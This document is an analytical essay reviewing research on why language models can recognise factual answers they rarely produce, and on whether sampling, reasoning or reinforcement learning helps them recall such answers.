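A right answer added to a hard question falls in one of the nearly empty cells. A probe that had learned only difficulty would score it as low as the wrong answers around it, so this flaw tends to hide knowledge. The preference for tidy database names, discussed in the previous section, could explain why Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked some inserted answers first, but this flaw could not do so by itself.

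The training method from the first section, which Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge-aware probing, uses only questions that the model answers correctly. It includes equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to these easy questions, so difficulty can't predict the label.

But this leaves both cells for hard questions empty, and greedy decoding was right on only about 21% of the test questions, so most of them were of a kind that the probe's training had left out. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary probe would have learned difficulty. They could do so by training a second probe on the same number of ordinary samples and comparing the two probes' K on the same test questions. If the ordinary probe did as well, the risk would be mostly theoretical for questions like these.

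Another option is to sample many answers to each hard question, keep the questions with at least one right answer, and train on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, such as "Blaenavon" and "Caerleon". This fills the cells for hard questions with realistic mistakes, but it leaves out every question for which the model never samples the right answer. For those, someone has to supply the right answer, and the probe may then learn to tell supplied answers from sampled ones.

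## Why can a model recognise a fact it fails to produce?

To answer the bus question from the first section, Gemma 2 9B has to make "Volvo Buses" more probable than every other name it could write, using only the question. When it judges that answer, it only has to choose between two labels, and it can use the name as well as the question.

### One rival or a thousand

A language model turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose training has raised the logit of the right name to 3 above that of every alternative. Against one alternative, the right name has a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. Against three it has 87%, and against 1,000 only 2%. The same logit advantage can therefore be enough for the model to recognise a fact in a two-way test, even though it almost never produces that fact when sampling.

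Greedy decoding would still return the right name here, because no single wrong name has a higher logit. That changes if one wrong name has an advantage over the others, as "BMW" probably did because a BMW engine is also called B58. If that name's logit is 5 above the rest, greedy decoding returns it every time. It doesn't affect the answer when someone asks only about the right name.

Longer answers face this competition at every token. If the first token of "Volvo Buses" loses to "BMW", the model never reaches the later tokens, however probable they would have been.

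A model can even judge perfectly and remain a hopeless generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this for a scorer that compares the probability a model gives an answer after some training, P(a|q), with the probability it gave before, P₀(a|q):

S(q, a) = β × ln[P(a|q) / P₀(a|q)]

where β is a positive constant. Suppose the training multiplies the probability of every right answer by c, which is greater than 1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects every answer equally, so each right answer now scores β × ln c above each wrong one. If c is 2 and the right answers had a total probability of one in a million, that total is now at most two in a million. The scorer ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the model still almost never produces a right one. The comparison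 with the earlier model is essential, because P(a|q) alone would rank the right answers far below the common wrong ones.

The theorem proves only that such a model can exist, so Razin and colleagues also trained one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training on pairs of one valid and one invalid route, the model scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, yet it did not generate a single correct cycle, even for graphs from its training data. Checking a route requires no stored knowledge, though, because the whole graph is in the prompt, so separate evidence is needed to show the same gap for facts.

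### The answer as a cue

The name in a candidate answer can itself help the model remember a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model asked who directed it was no more likely to give her name than a random one.

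Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the training on six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and added a multiple-choice test. Some of the invented facts put the name first and others put the description first. The ranges below cover all six models. The figure for written answers is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply.

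| Order in training | Question asks for | Written answer | Choice from four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |

Models trained on text that put a person's name before their description almost never produced the name when given the description, but usually picked it from four options. When Lin and colleagues asked four of these models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name, the fact began with a name 82–97% of the time. A model can thus take a name from the options, recall what it learned about that person and check whether it fits the description. This recall runs in the same direction as the training text, from name to description, so the model needs to be given the name first.

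When training had put the description first, the models could write the name but did only about as well as guessing when they had to choose it from four options. They again tended to start from the names, which did not help with these facts. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him. So a model can also fail to recognise a fact it readily produces. The result also makes it unlikely that the models were just choosing the name that had appeared near the description in training, since that strategy would have worked in either order.

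A truth probe that reads the activations after a candidate answer could benefit from the same cue. If the model links "Volvo Buses" to the B58 but not the reverse, the link may appear in the activations only once the name is in the text.

The one-way pattern comes at least partly from how models are trained. Most learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which instead learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of tokens don't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

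### How a fact is learned, lost and replaced

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked how well models could produce and judge facts during training. They invented 150 facts, for example that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight models on these sentences, with no questions in the training data. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the data, they asked each model what cured the disease and, separately, whether Hoibalbali did.

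All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. At some stages a model judged well above chance while producing almost none of the answers. With more training, production usually caught up, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't notice the gap.

Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off. It stayed higher in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the original facts. An answer that a model almost never gives may therefore be one it would have given earlier in its training.

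Finally, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every sentence about a fact and trained the models again. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new sentences never said the old answer was wrong.

#### Why a model can accept both answers

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so training that makes the new answer more probable must make others less probable. When a model instead judges each answer separately as true or false, it can accept one without rejecting another. In the bus example, P(True) was above 0.9 for both "BMW" and "Volvo". This lets a model recognise an answer it never gives, but also lets it keep accepting an answer it should have dropped.

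The double acceptance also casts doubt on what the models had learned to judge in the first two phases. The false claims in those phases paired an invented name with a real thing, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could reject such a claim because it had never seen the two together, even if it couldn't tell the right cure from another name it had linked to the same disease. The models failed the harder test posed by the old answers in the third phase.

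A high probe score may mean only that the model once learned to connect the answer with the question. Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test is stricter than a yes/no question, because the inserted correct answer must outscore every wrong answer the model sampled. But those samples may not include the most confusing alternatives, such as a singer's former record label or a novelist's ex-husband. Inserting such wrong answers as well would show whether a probe detects the correct answer or any answer with a real connection to the question.

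### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They couldn't see the training data, so they chose three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage. From most to least covered, these were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores from the American basketball league NBA, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. To make false claims, they moved the index by up to 2%, changed the basketball scores by up to ten points, and altered two of the five main lottery numbers.

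With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor judge the answers, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. In between, they were better at judging answers than producing them. The models tended to do better on recent events than on older ones, but they didn't reach the highest level on lottery numbers from any year. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

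Comparing these percentages directly exaggerates the gap. Someone who flips a coin judges half of all claims correctly but will almost never produce the score of a basketball game. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers, always judges correctly when it knows and guesses when it doesn't. Its accuracy at judging is then k + (1 − k)/2, which gives

k = 2 × accuracy − 1

For the 2013 games, the average accuracy at judging was 84%, so k is 68%, still well above the 50% that GPT 5.4 could produce. But the same correction removes the gap in the averages over all three kinds of event.

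| Model | Produces the answer | Judges correctly | Judging, corrected for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The correction is crude because a model can misjudge a claim even when it knows the answer. The averages can also hide a real gap between recognition and production for moderately covered events, but they provide no evidence that the models recognise many more answers than they produce. The training experiments are better evidence of a gap, because the models in them judged claims more accurately than chance while producing almost none of the answers.

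A fourth test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models accepted a wrong song for a given week and rank more often if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a milder multi-verse state. A simpler possibility is that the models remember roughly when a song was popular, but not the exact week.

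### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had encoded a fact by prompting it with Wikipedia passages it had probably seen in training, so they didn't need access to its parameters. One passage describes how the Scottish band Love and Money formed and stops just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model had to complete the sentence eight times and answer a question placed after the passage eight times, in both cases without thinking first. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right.

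Recall required the same threshold on all four questions asked without the passage, which is much harder than passing one of two tasks. If the passage made no difference and a model passed each task independently 90% of the time, it would still encode 99% of the facts but recall only 66%. Results on related questions tend to be correlated, so the real distortion is smaller. Even so, the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall directly, a quarter to a third, probably overestimates the share they store but can't produce.

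Comparing two groups of facts under the same rule is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, close to the 99.5% it encoded from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, however, it directly recalled only 63.3% from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction but 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. This fits the idea that the named answer works as a cue, and it extends the evidence to much larger models and real facts.

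Larger models store more facts and recall a larger share of them, but they also have more stored facts that they fail to recall. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Of the facts it did encode, it directly recalled about 6% at the smaller size and 47% at the larger. The facts it encoded but could not directly recall still rose from 13% to 40% of the total.

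#### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues then let the models reason before answering. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20% of those they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, the difference between direct and reversed questions shrank from nine points to two.

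With thinking, right answers became more consistent in most of the models trained to reason. More varied answers can't explain this, since they would only make a right answer turn up occasionally. The facts also needed no chain of reasoning, so the researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps these models retrieve what they have stored. Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to give at least one right answer but less consistent. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts despite having encoded them.

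Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit from raising the reasoning effort from low to medium. The change barely affected how many answers the models produced, and it made the GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false claims. The two results may be compatible, because the first came from turning thinking on, not from increasing it. A band's history also offers related facts that could help a model recall the answer, while a lottery draw offers almost none.

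#### Hidden knowledge or missing context

Calderon and colleagues suggest that their results could explain hidden knowledge, which seems to show up only in a model's activations. On this view, the model can also output these facts, but only when the prompt resembles the text it learned them from.

They did not test this with probes, and their own results are mixed. Supplying the original passage helped a great deal, but none of 104 comparisons between a question that closely followed the source and a more natural version showed a significant difference. If context matters, then, it has to do more than change the wording. One could test the idea by taking the questions for which Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the inserted answer first, and giving the model a passage about the subject that stops just before the answer. If the model then wrote the answer, its output would show that it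 held the fact, without any need to examine its activations.

A Wikipedia passage is also only indirect evidence of what a model saw in training. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check directly because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They report that the models' activations separated rare facts with 84% success, but the models expressed only 54% of them. These figures come from different kinds of test, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much knowledge is lost.

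Ye and colleagues also found that models judged their own answers well on material from their training and about as well as chance on later events, but this contrast is weaker than it looks. On web facts from its training data, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 80% of the time and judged its answers correctly 80% of the time, which it could have achieved by approving every answer. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 70% of the time but judged its answers correctly only 34% of the time, close to the 30% it would get by rejecting every answer.

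### Where the gap disappears or reverses

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found that judging had almost no advantage over producing on factual questions. They had several Qwen-2 models answer each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 128 times. Each model then scored its own answers using a measure much like P(True), and the researchers kept only the high-scoring ones. This improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. The researchers suggest that producing and judging a fact both depend on whether the model learned it, so judging adds little.

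Davidson and colleagues respond that models have seen these facts often enough to be as good at producing them as at judging them. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since even the 72-billion-parameter model answered only 41% of the questions correctly.

The selection effect is a better explanation. Filtering can only help on questions where the model sampled both right and wrong answers. Song and colleagues also limited sampling at each step to the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so the model could never produce an answer that began with a token outside that set. Their result is good evidence that models gain little from filtering their own answers to factual questions, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would recognise a right answer that someone else supplied.

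In another experiment, they repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the maths solutions it had approved. Its accuracy with a few samples rose, but its coverage with many samples fell. They suggest that one possible reason is that the model failed to approve right answers it rarely gave.

A model may also judge answers poorly even when they are easy to check. A few simple rules determine whether a four-by-four sudoku solution is right, but most models gained nothing from judging their own solutions, though Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%.

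West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that a model's ability to generate can exceed its ability to understand. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right one from a list. Their claim compares models with people, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a model can judge some facts better than it produces them.

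Whether recognising a right answer is easier than producing one also depends on the task. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and a writer needs to find only one, while a judge may have to reject a summary with a single subtle error. A question about who made a bus has only one or two right answers, so producing one is harder, and most wrong answers are easy to reject. How easy they are to reject depends on how they were chosen. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were on unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

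## Can a model be brought to propose its rarely given answers?

A scorer can pick a rarely given answer only if the model first writes it. Changing the sampling settings, the prompt or the model's training can make the model do that without supplying the answer. But the gain may disappear as the number of samples grows. If a method raises the probability of a right answer from 0.1% to 1% per sample, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) rises from 9.5% to 63% with 100 samples. With 10,000 samples, coverage would be close to 100% even without the method. Such a method only moves probability among answers the model could already produce. To add new answers to that set, a method has to keep coverage higher however many samples are drawn, and researchers usually stop at 100 to 256.

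### Temperature and prompts for variety

Suppose a model gives its most common wrong answer 90% of the time, the right answer 0.1% of the time, and each of 990 other wrong answers 0.01% of the time. If each answer is a single token, sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces every probability with its square root, then rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer's probability rises to 0.29%, so its chance of appearing in 100 samples rises from 9.5% to 25%. But those samples contain about 88 different wrong answers instead of 11. The scorer in the earlier normal-curve example would rank the right answer above 11 wrong ones about two times in three, and above 88 about one time in three. The chance that the system returns the right answer therefore rises only from about 6% to about 9%.

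Many systems also drop the least probable tokens at each step, which gives some answers a probability of exactly zero. Removing that cut-off makes those answers possible, but most of them will be nonsense.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took a model whose training had made its solutions less varied and raised the temperature until its output was as varied as the original model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original model's.

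One can instead prompt the model for several different answers in one reply. If the model never repeats itself, the remaining answers share the probability of those it has already given. In the example above, ruling out the favourite would multiply the right answer's probability by ten, to 1%, but would do the same for the 990 other wrong answers. The right answer would appear sooner, but the set of answers the model can give would stay the same.

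### Reading the tokens the model did not choose

Instead of sampling, a researcher can inspect the tokens that a model ranked highly but didn't choose. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of the k most probable tokens matches the right answer. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the paper reports a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9%. Its appendix gives lower Hits@5 figures, between 37% and 48% depending on how common the subject is.

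These figures are hard to interpret because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "and" would match "Alexander". Tao and colleagues don't report how often an unrelated token would pass this test. On questions about the most common subjects, the small model Qwen2-1.5B had a Hits@100 of 75.3% but answered only 1.2% correctly. Its Hits@100 was almost as high for obscure subjects, at 70.8%. Tao and colleagues take such small differences as a sign that models retain obscure facts, but accidental matches would produce the same pattern.

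Their second experiment is more informative because it required complete answers. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. The researchers blocked tokens that begin with "uns", along with other uninformative tokens, and had each model continue from the most probable remaining token. On the common subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, the largest gain, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B.

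For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%, far below the 90.5% one might expect from its Hits@100. More than half of its original replies were uninformative. If the filter replaced all of them, fewer than one in thirteen of the new answers were right. By removing uninformative replies, the filter shifts probability among answers that ordinary sampling could also have produced. Tao and colleagues present it as a way to measure suppressed answers, not as something to deploy.

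### Writing new candidates from a verifier's comments

A verifier that explains its judgments produces information that reranking doesn't use. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's method, the model first checks each candidate against a list of requirements. If every candidate scores below 0.5, or at least three judgments on essential requirements remain unresolved, the model writes three new candidates: a repair of the top candidate, a repair of the runner-up, and a fresh attempt with a different approach. The verifier then compares the usable new candidates with the original winner.

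Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote five initial candidates for each of 1,055 programming problems, and all five were wrong on 117 problems. The method solved 18 of these. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 7 of 215 such problems. A reranker could not have solved any of them, because it only chooses among existing candidates. But the system also returned wrong programs for 18 problems where one of Gemma's initial candidates was right, so its final accuracy was 88.9%, the same as the share of problems with at least one correct initial candidate. Selecting only among the initial candidates reached 87.6%.

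Tomihari and Ichikawa did not compare the repairs with drawing three more ordinary samples. If a model solves a problem on 5% of tries, five samples would contain no correct answer 77% of the time, and three more would contain one 14% of the time, close to the 15% that the repairs achieved with Gemma. The new candidates could also be up to twice as long as the originals. The comments may have helped, but the extra attempts and length could explain much of the gain.

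The method is probably less useful for obscure facts. A failed test can show a programmer what to fix, but a comment that BMW did not make a bus doesn't reveal who did. The model also has to detect that its candidates are wrong. In the bus example, P(True) was 0.941 for "BMW", so a system that used this score as its trigger would not have prompted the model for new candidates.

### Letting the model reason before it answers

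When a model reasons first, it writes a text c and then an answer that depends on that text. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the texts the model might write:

P(a|q) = Σ P(c|q) × P(a|q, c)

Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries when it answers directly. If it reasons first, and in one try out of ten recalls something that raises this chance to 30%, the overall probability becomes about 3%. The chance that at least one of 100 samples is right then rises from 9.5% to about 95%.

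In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions on the same four kinds of fact as in the 2025 experiments that inserted reference answers. Four of the researchers had also worked on those experiments.

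Reasoning raised coverage for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as the number of samples grew to 100. Coverage nearly doubled for Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, but that result exaggerates the effect to an unknown degree because Qwen's sampling settings differed between modes. At each step, Qwen could choose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability with reasoning off, or 95% with reasoning on. Gemini 2.5 Flash used identical settings in both modes and still benefited, so the main finding doesn't depend on Qwen.

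Most of the questions needed no chain of reasoning. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that the more complex ones benefited more from thinking. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers many facts a model has encoded but can't recall directly.

The researchers describe the additional answers as effectively unreachable without reasoning, but 100 samples can't establish that, since an answer missing from all of them could still have a probability of about 3%. The widening gap doesn't establish it either. In the example at the start of this section, raising an answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% produces a gap that widens up to a few hundred samples and then closes. Reasoning clearly raises coverage at the numbers of samples people use, but it may do so by making rare answers more likely.

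#### Filler text and related facts

Two experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash tested why reasoning helps. In one, the researchers replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit came at least partly from the length. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. Coverage on SimpleQA-Verified improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

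With its full reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Meaningless text therefore recovered most of the gain on a single attempt. It still fell short of full reasoning, mainly, it seems, in coverage over many samples.

The other experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning explains the rest. A language model extracted the facts stated in each reasoning text and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. The researchers then gave the remaining facts to Gemini with reasoning switched off. The facts recovered most of the coverage gain from reasoning and did considerably better than filler of the same length. For example, Gemini got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered directly, but named him correctly when given its own list of the other kings.

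A list of recalled facts might leak the answer, since the main filter kept any fact that mentioned the name in another context. The researchers therefore repeated the test after removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The gain was smaller but still well above the gain from filler. The recalled facts seem to work as cues, much as a candidate's name does when a model judges it, except that the model supplies these cues itself.

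#### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can also invent the facts it uses as cues. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts written for the same question. The difference was much smaller but remained. On a plot of accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them, the fitted line had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because an unlucky start to a text could lead to both. Replacing a true fact with a false one in the same text would be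 a more direct test.

Keeping only texts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filter selects among candidates, so it can't raise coverage. It also depends on a search engine that might look up the answer.

### Training a model to recall

In reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to each training question, a grader assigns rewards, and an update makes the rewarded answers more probable. Ma and Hewitt (2026) used this method in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* to improve how models reason about facts. They first found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points across four models that already reasoned by default. On maths problems, the same addition lowered accuracy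 in three of the four. Presumably, the models had learned in training to reason well about maths but less well about facts.

They then trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning raised accuracy much less, to 63.8% and 31.5%. On SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant.

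Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the reasoning itself. The average text grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the right answer earlier. They measured accuracy, not coverage, so the training may only have increased how often the model gave answers it already gave sometimes.

#### Rewards without reasoning

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a short answer without any reasoning. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training data, so the models could not improve by memorising answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent.

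| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain was about 27%. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. Majority voting over 32 samples from the untrained models gained very little.

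Some of the improvement may come from clearer answers. Yang and colleagues used a language model as the grader and compared its verdicts with people's on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 8 more outputs after training (64, up from 56), while the grader accepted 14 more (59, up from 45). The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 right answers before training and only 5 afterwards, which inflates the measured gain. The samples are too small to say by how much. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also achieved most of the gain that reinforcement learning did, so part of the benefit there may come from learning what sort of answer the dataset expects.

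Yang and colleagues also drew 128 samples per question before training. Among the test questions that the models had got wrong with greedy decoding, the trained models correctly answered about 52% of those for which 9 to 16 samples had been right, and 6–13% of those for which none had been. An answer missing from 128 samples could still have had a probability of up to about 2.3%, and a strict grader may have missed some correct samples. Even so, training turned answers that were at best rare into the models' first choices, without rewarding those particular facts.

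Coverage shows that most of the change was a shift in probability. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. The gap then narrowed until the two curves nearly met at 256 samples. Training is still a large improvement for a scorer that compares 20 or 50 candidates, because more of the candidate sets will contain a right answer, but it adds little if the scorer can compare 256.

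### The selection effect inside training

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model samples. Yang and colleagues used a common method that compares each answer's reward r with the other rewards for the same question:

A = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If one of five samples is right, that sample gets an A of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If four of the five are right, each right one gets only 0.5. If all five are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

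When a model rarely gives the right answer, most groups of samples contain no right answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that all eight samples in a group are wrong 92.3% of the time when the probability p of a right answer is 1%, and 98.4% of the time when p is 0.2%. The grader here corresponds to the scorer, and however accurate it is, it can't reward a right answer that the model didn't sample.

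Yang and colleagues found that questions with no right answer in 128 samples can still be useful for training. They trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from different groups. Training only on questions with no right answer recovered 83% of the gain from the full dataset, compared with 70% for questions with 3 to 64 right answers and 31% for those with at least 65.

The formula for A helps explain this, since a rare success gets a much larger push than a common one. But the model has to succeed first. In eight passes through the data with five samples each, it makes 40 attempts at a question. If p stayed at 0.1%, it would have a 4% chance of succeeding at least once. Training on other questions can raise p in the meantime, and the average reward on the zero-hit questions did start very low and climb steadily.

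The selection effect therefore determines which answers earn rewards, but those rewards can also improve recall of other facts, because the model uses the same parameters to answer every question. The improvement on test questions shows this directly. Recall also improved when Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another.

SimpleQA was the exception. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since the models began with only about 4–5% of answers right. The models also had only 2,000 SimpleQA questions to train on, compared with 10,000 from Natural Questions. But models trained on the other datasets, where rewards were plentiful, also improved little on SimpleQA. More likely, models of this size hold few of those facts, or hold them too weakly for this training to help.

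### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the original model?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether such training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The debate is mostly about maths and code, where a program checks the answers. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the original models they came from. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a maths test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 samples than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers took 25 simple maths problems that the original model rarely got right, read its solutions that reached the right answer, and found at least one sound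 solution for 24 of the problems. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions more frequent but loses some rare ones.

Zhou proposes a mechanism for the losses. As long as every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, that problem doesn't affect the updates, but updates from other problems keep making the model's output less varied. A rare correct solution can disappear before the model samples it often enough for training to reinforce it. To prevent this, Zhou drew eight samples from the original model for each problem. If all eight were wrong, training kept the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying the usual update. This improved both single-sample accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary training.

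Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that falling coverage can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is almost 100%, so further training on that problem can hardly raise coverage but can reduce variety. In their run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass raised single-sample accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

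Yuan and colleagues also found that some problems with no right solution in 256 samples became solvable during training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance could explain some of these changes, which weakens the evidence. A problem with p = 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing no right solutions in 256 samples and a 40% chance of producing at least one in the next 256, even if the model doesn't change. Their other experiment is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, coverage with 256 samples rose above the original model's on difficult tests. As with Yang and colleagues' factual questions, the most useful training problems were those with the fewest observed successes.

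Part of the disagreement is about which answers count as within a model's reach. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this kind can make no progress if the original model never produces a right answer. But a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so "never" has to mean "not within a given number of samples". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Similarly, a model that knows nothing about the Ellerby library could eventually produce the name Ruth Calder, so producing it eventually isn't evidence that a model knows the answer.

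Facts also differ from maths in how a model could reach a new answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple steps a model already manages into longer solutions it could not previously produce. A model can't work out a musician's record label this way if it has never encountered the name. For such questions, training can make a stored fact easier to produce or teach the model to guess better, but right-or-wrong rewards on other facts can't supply a missing one.

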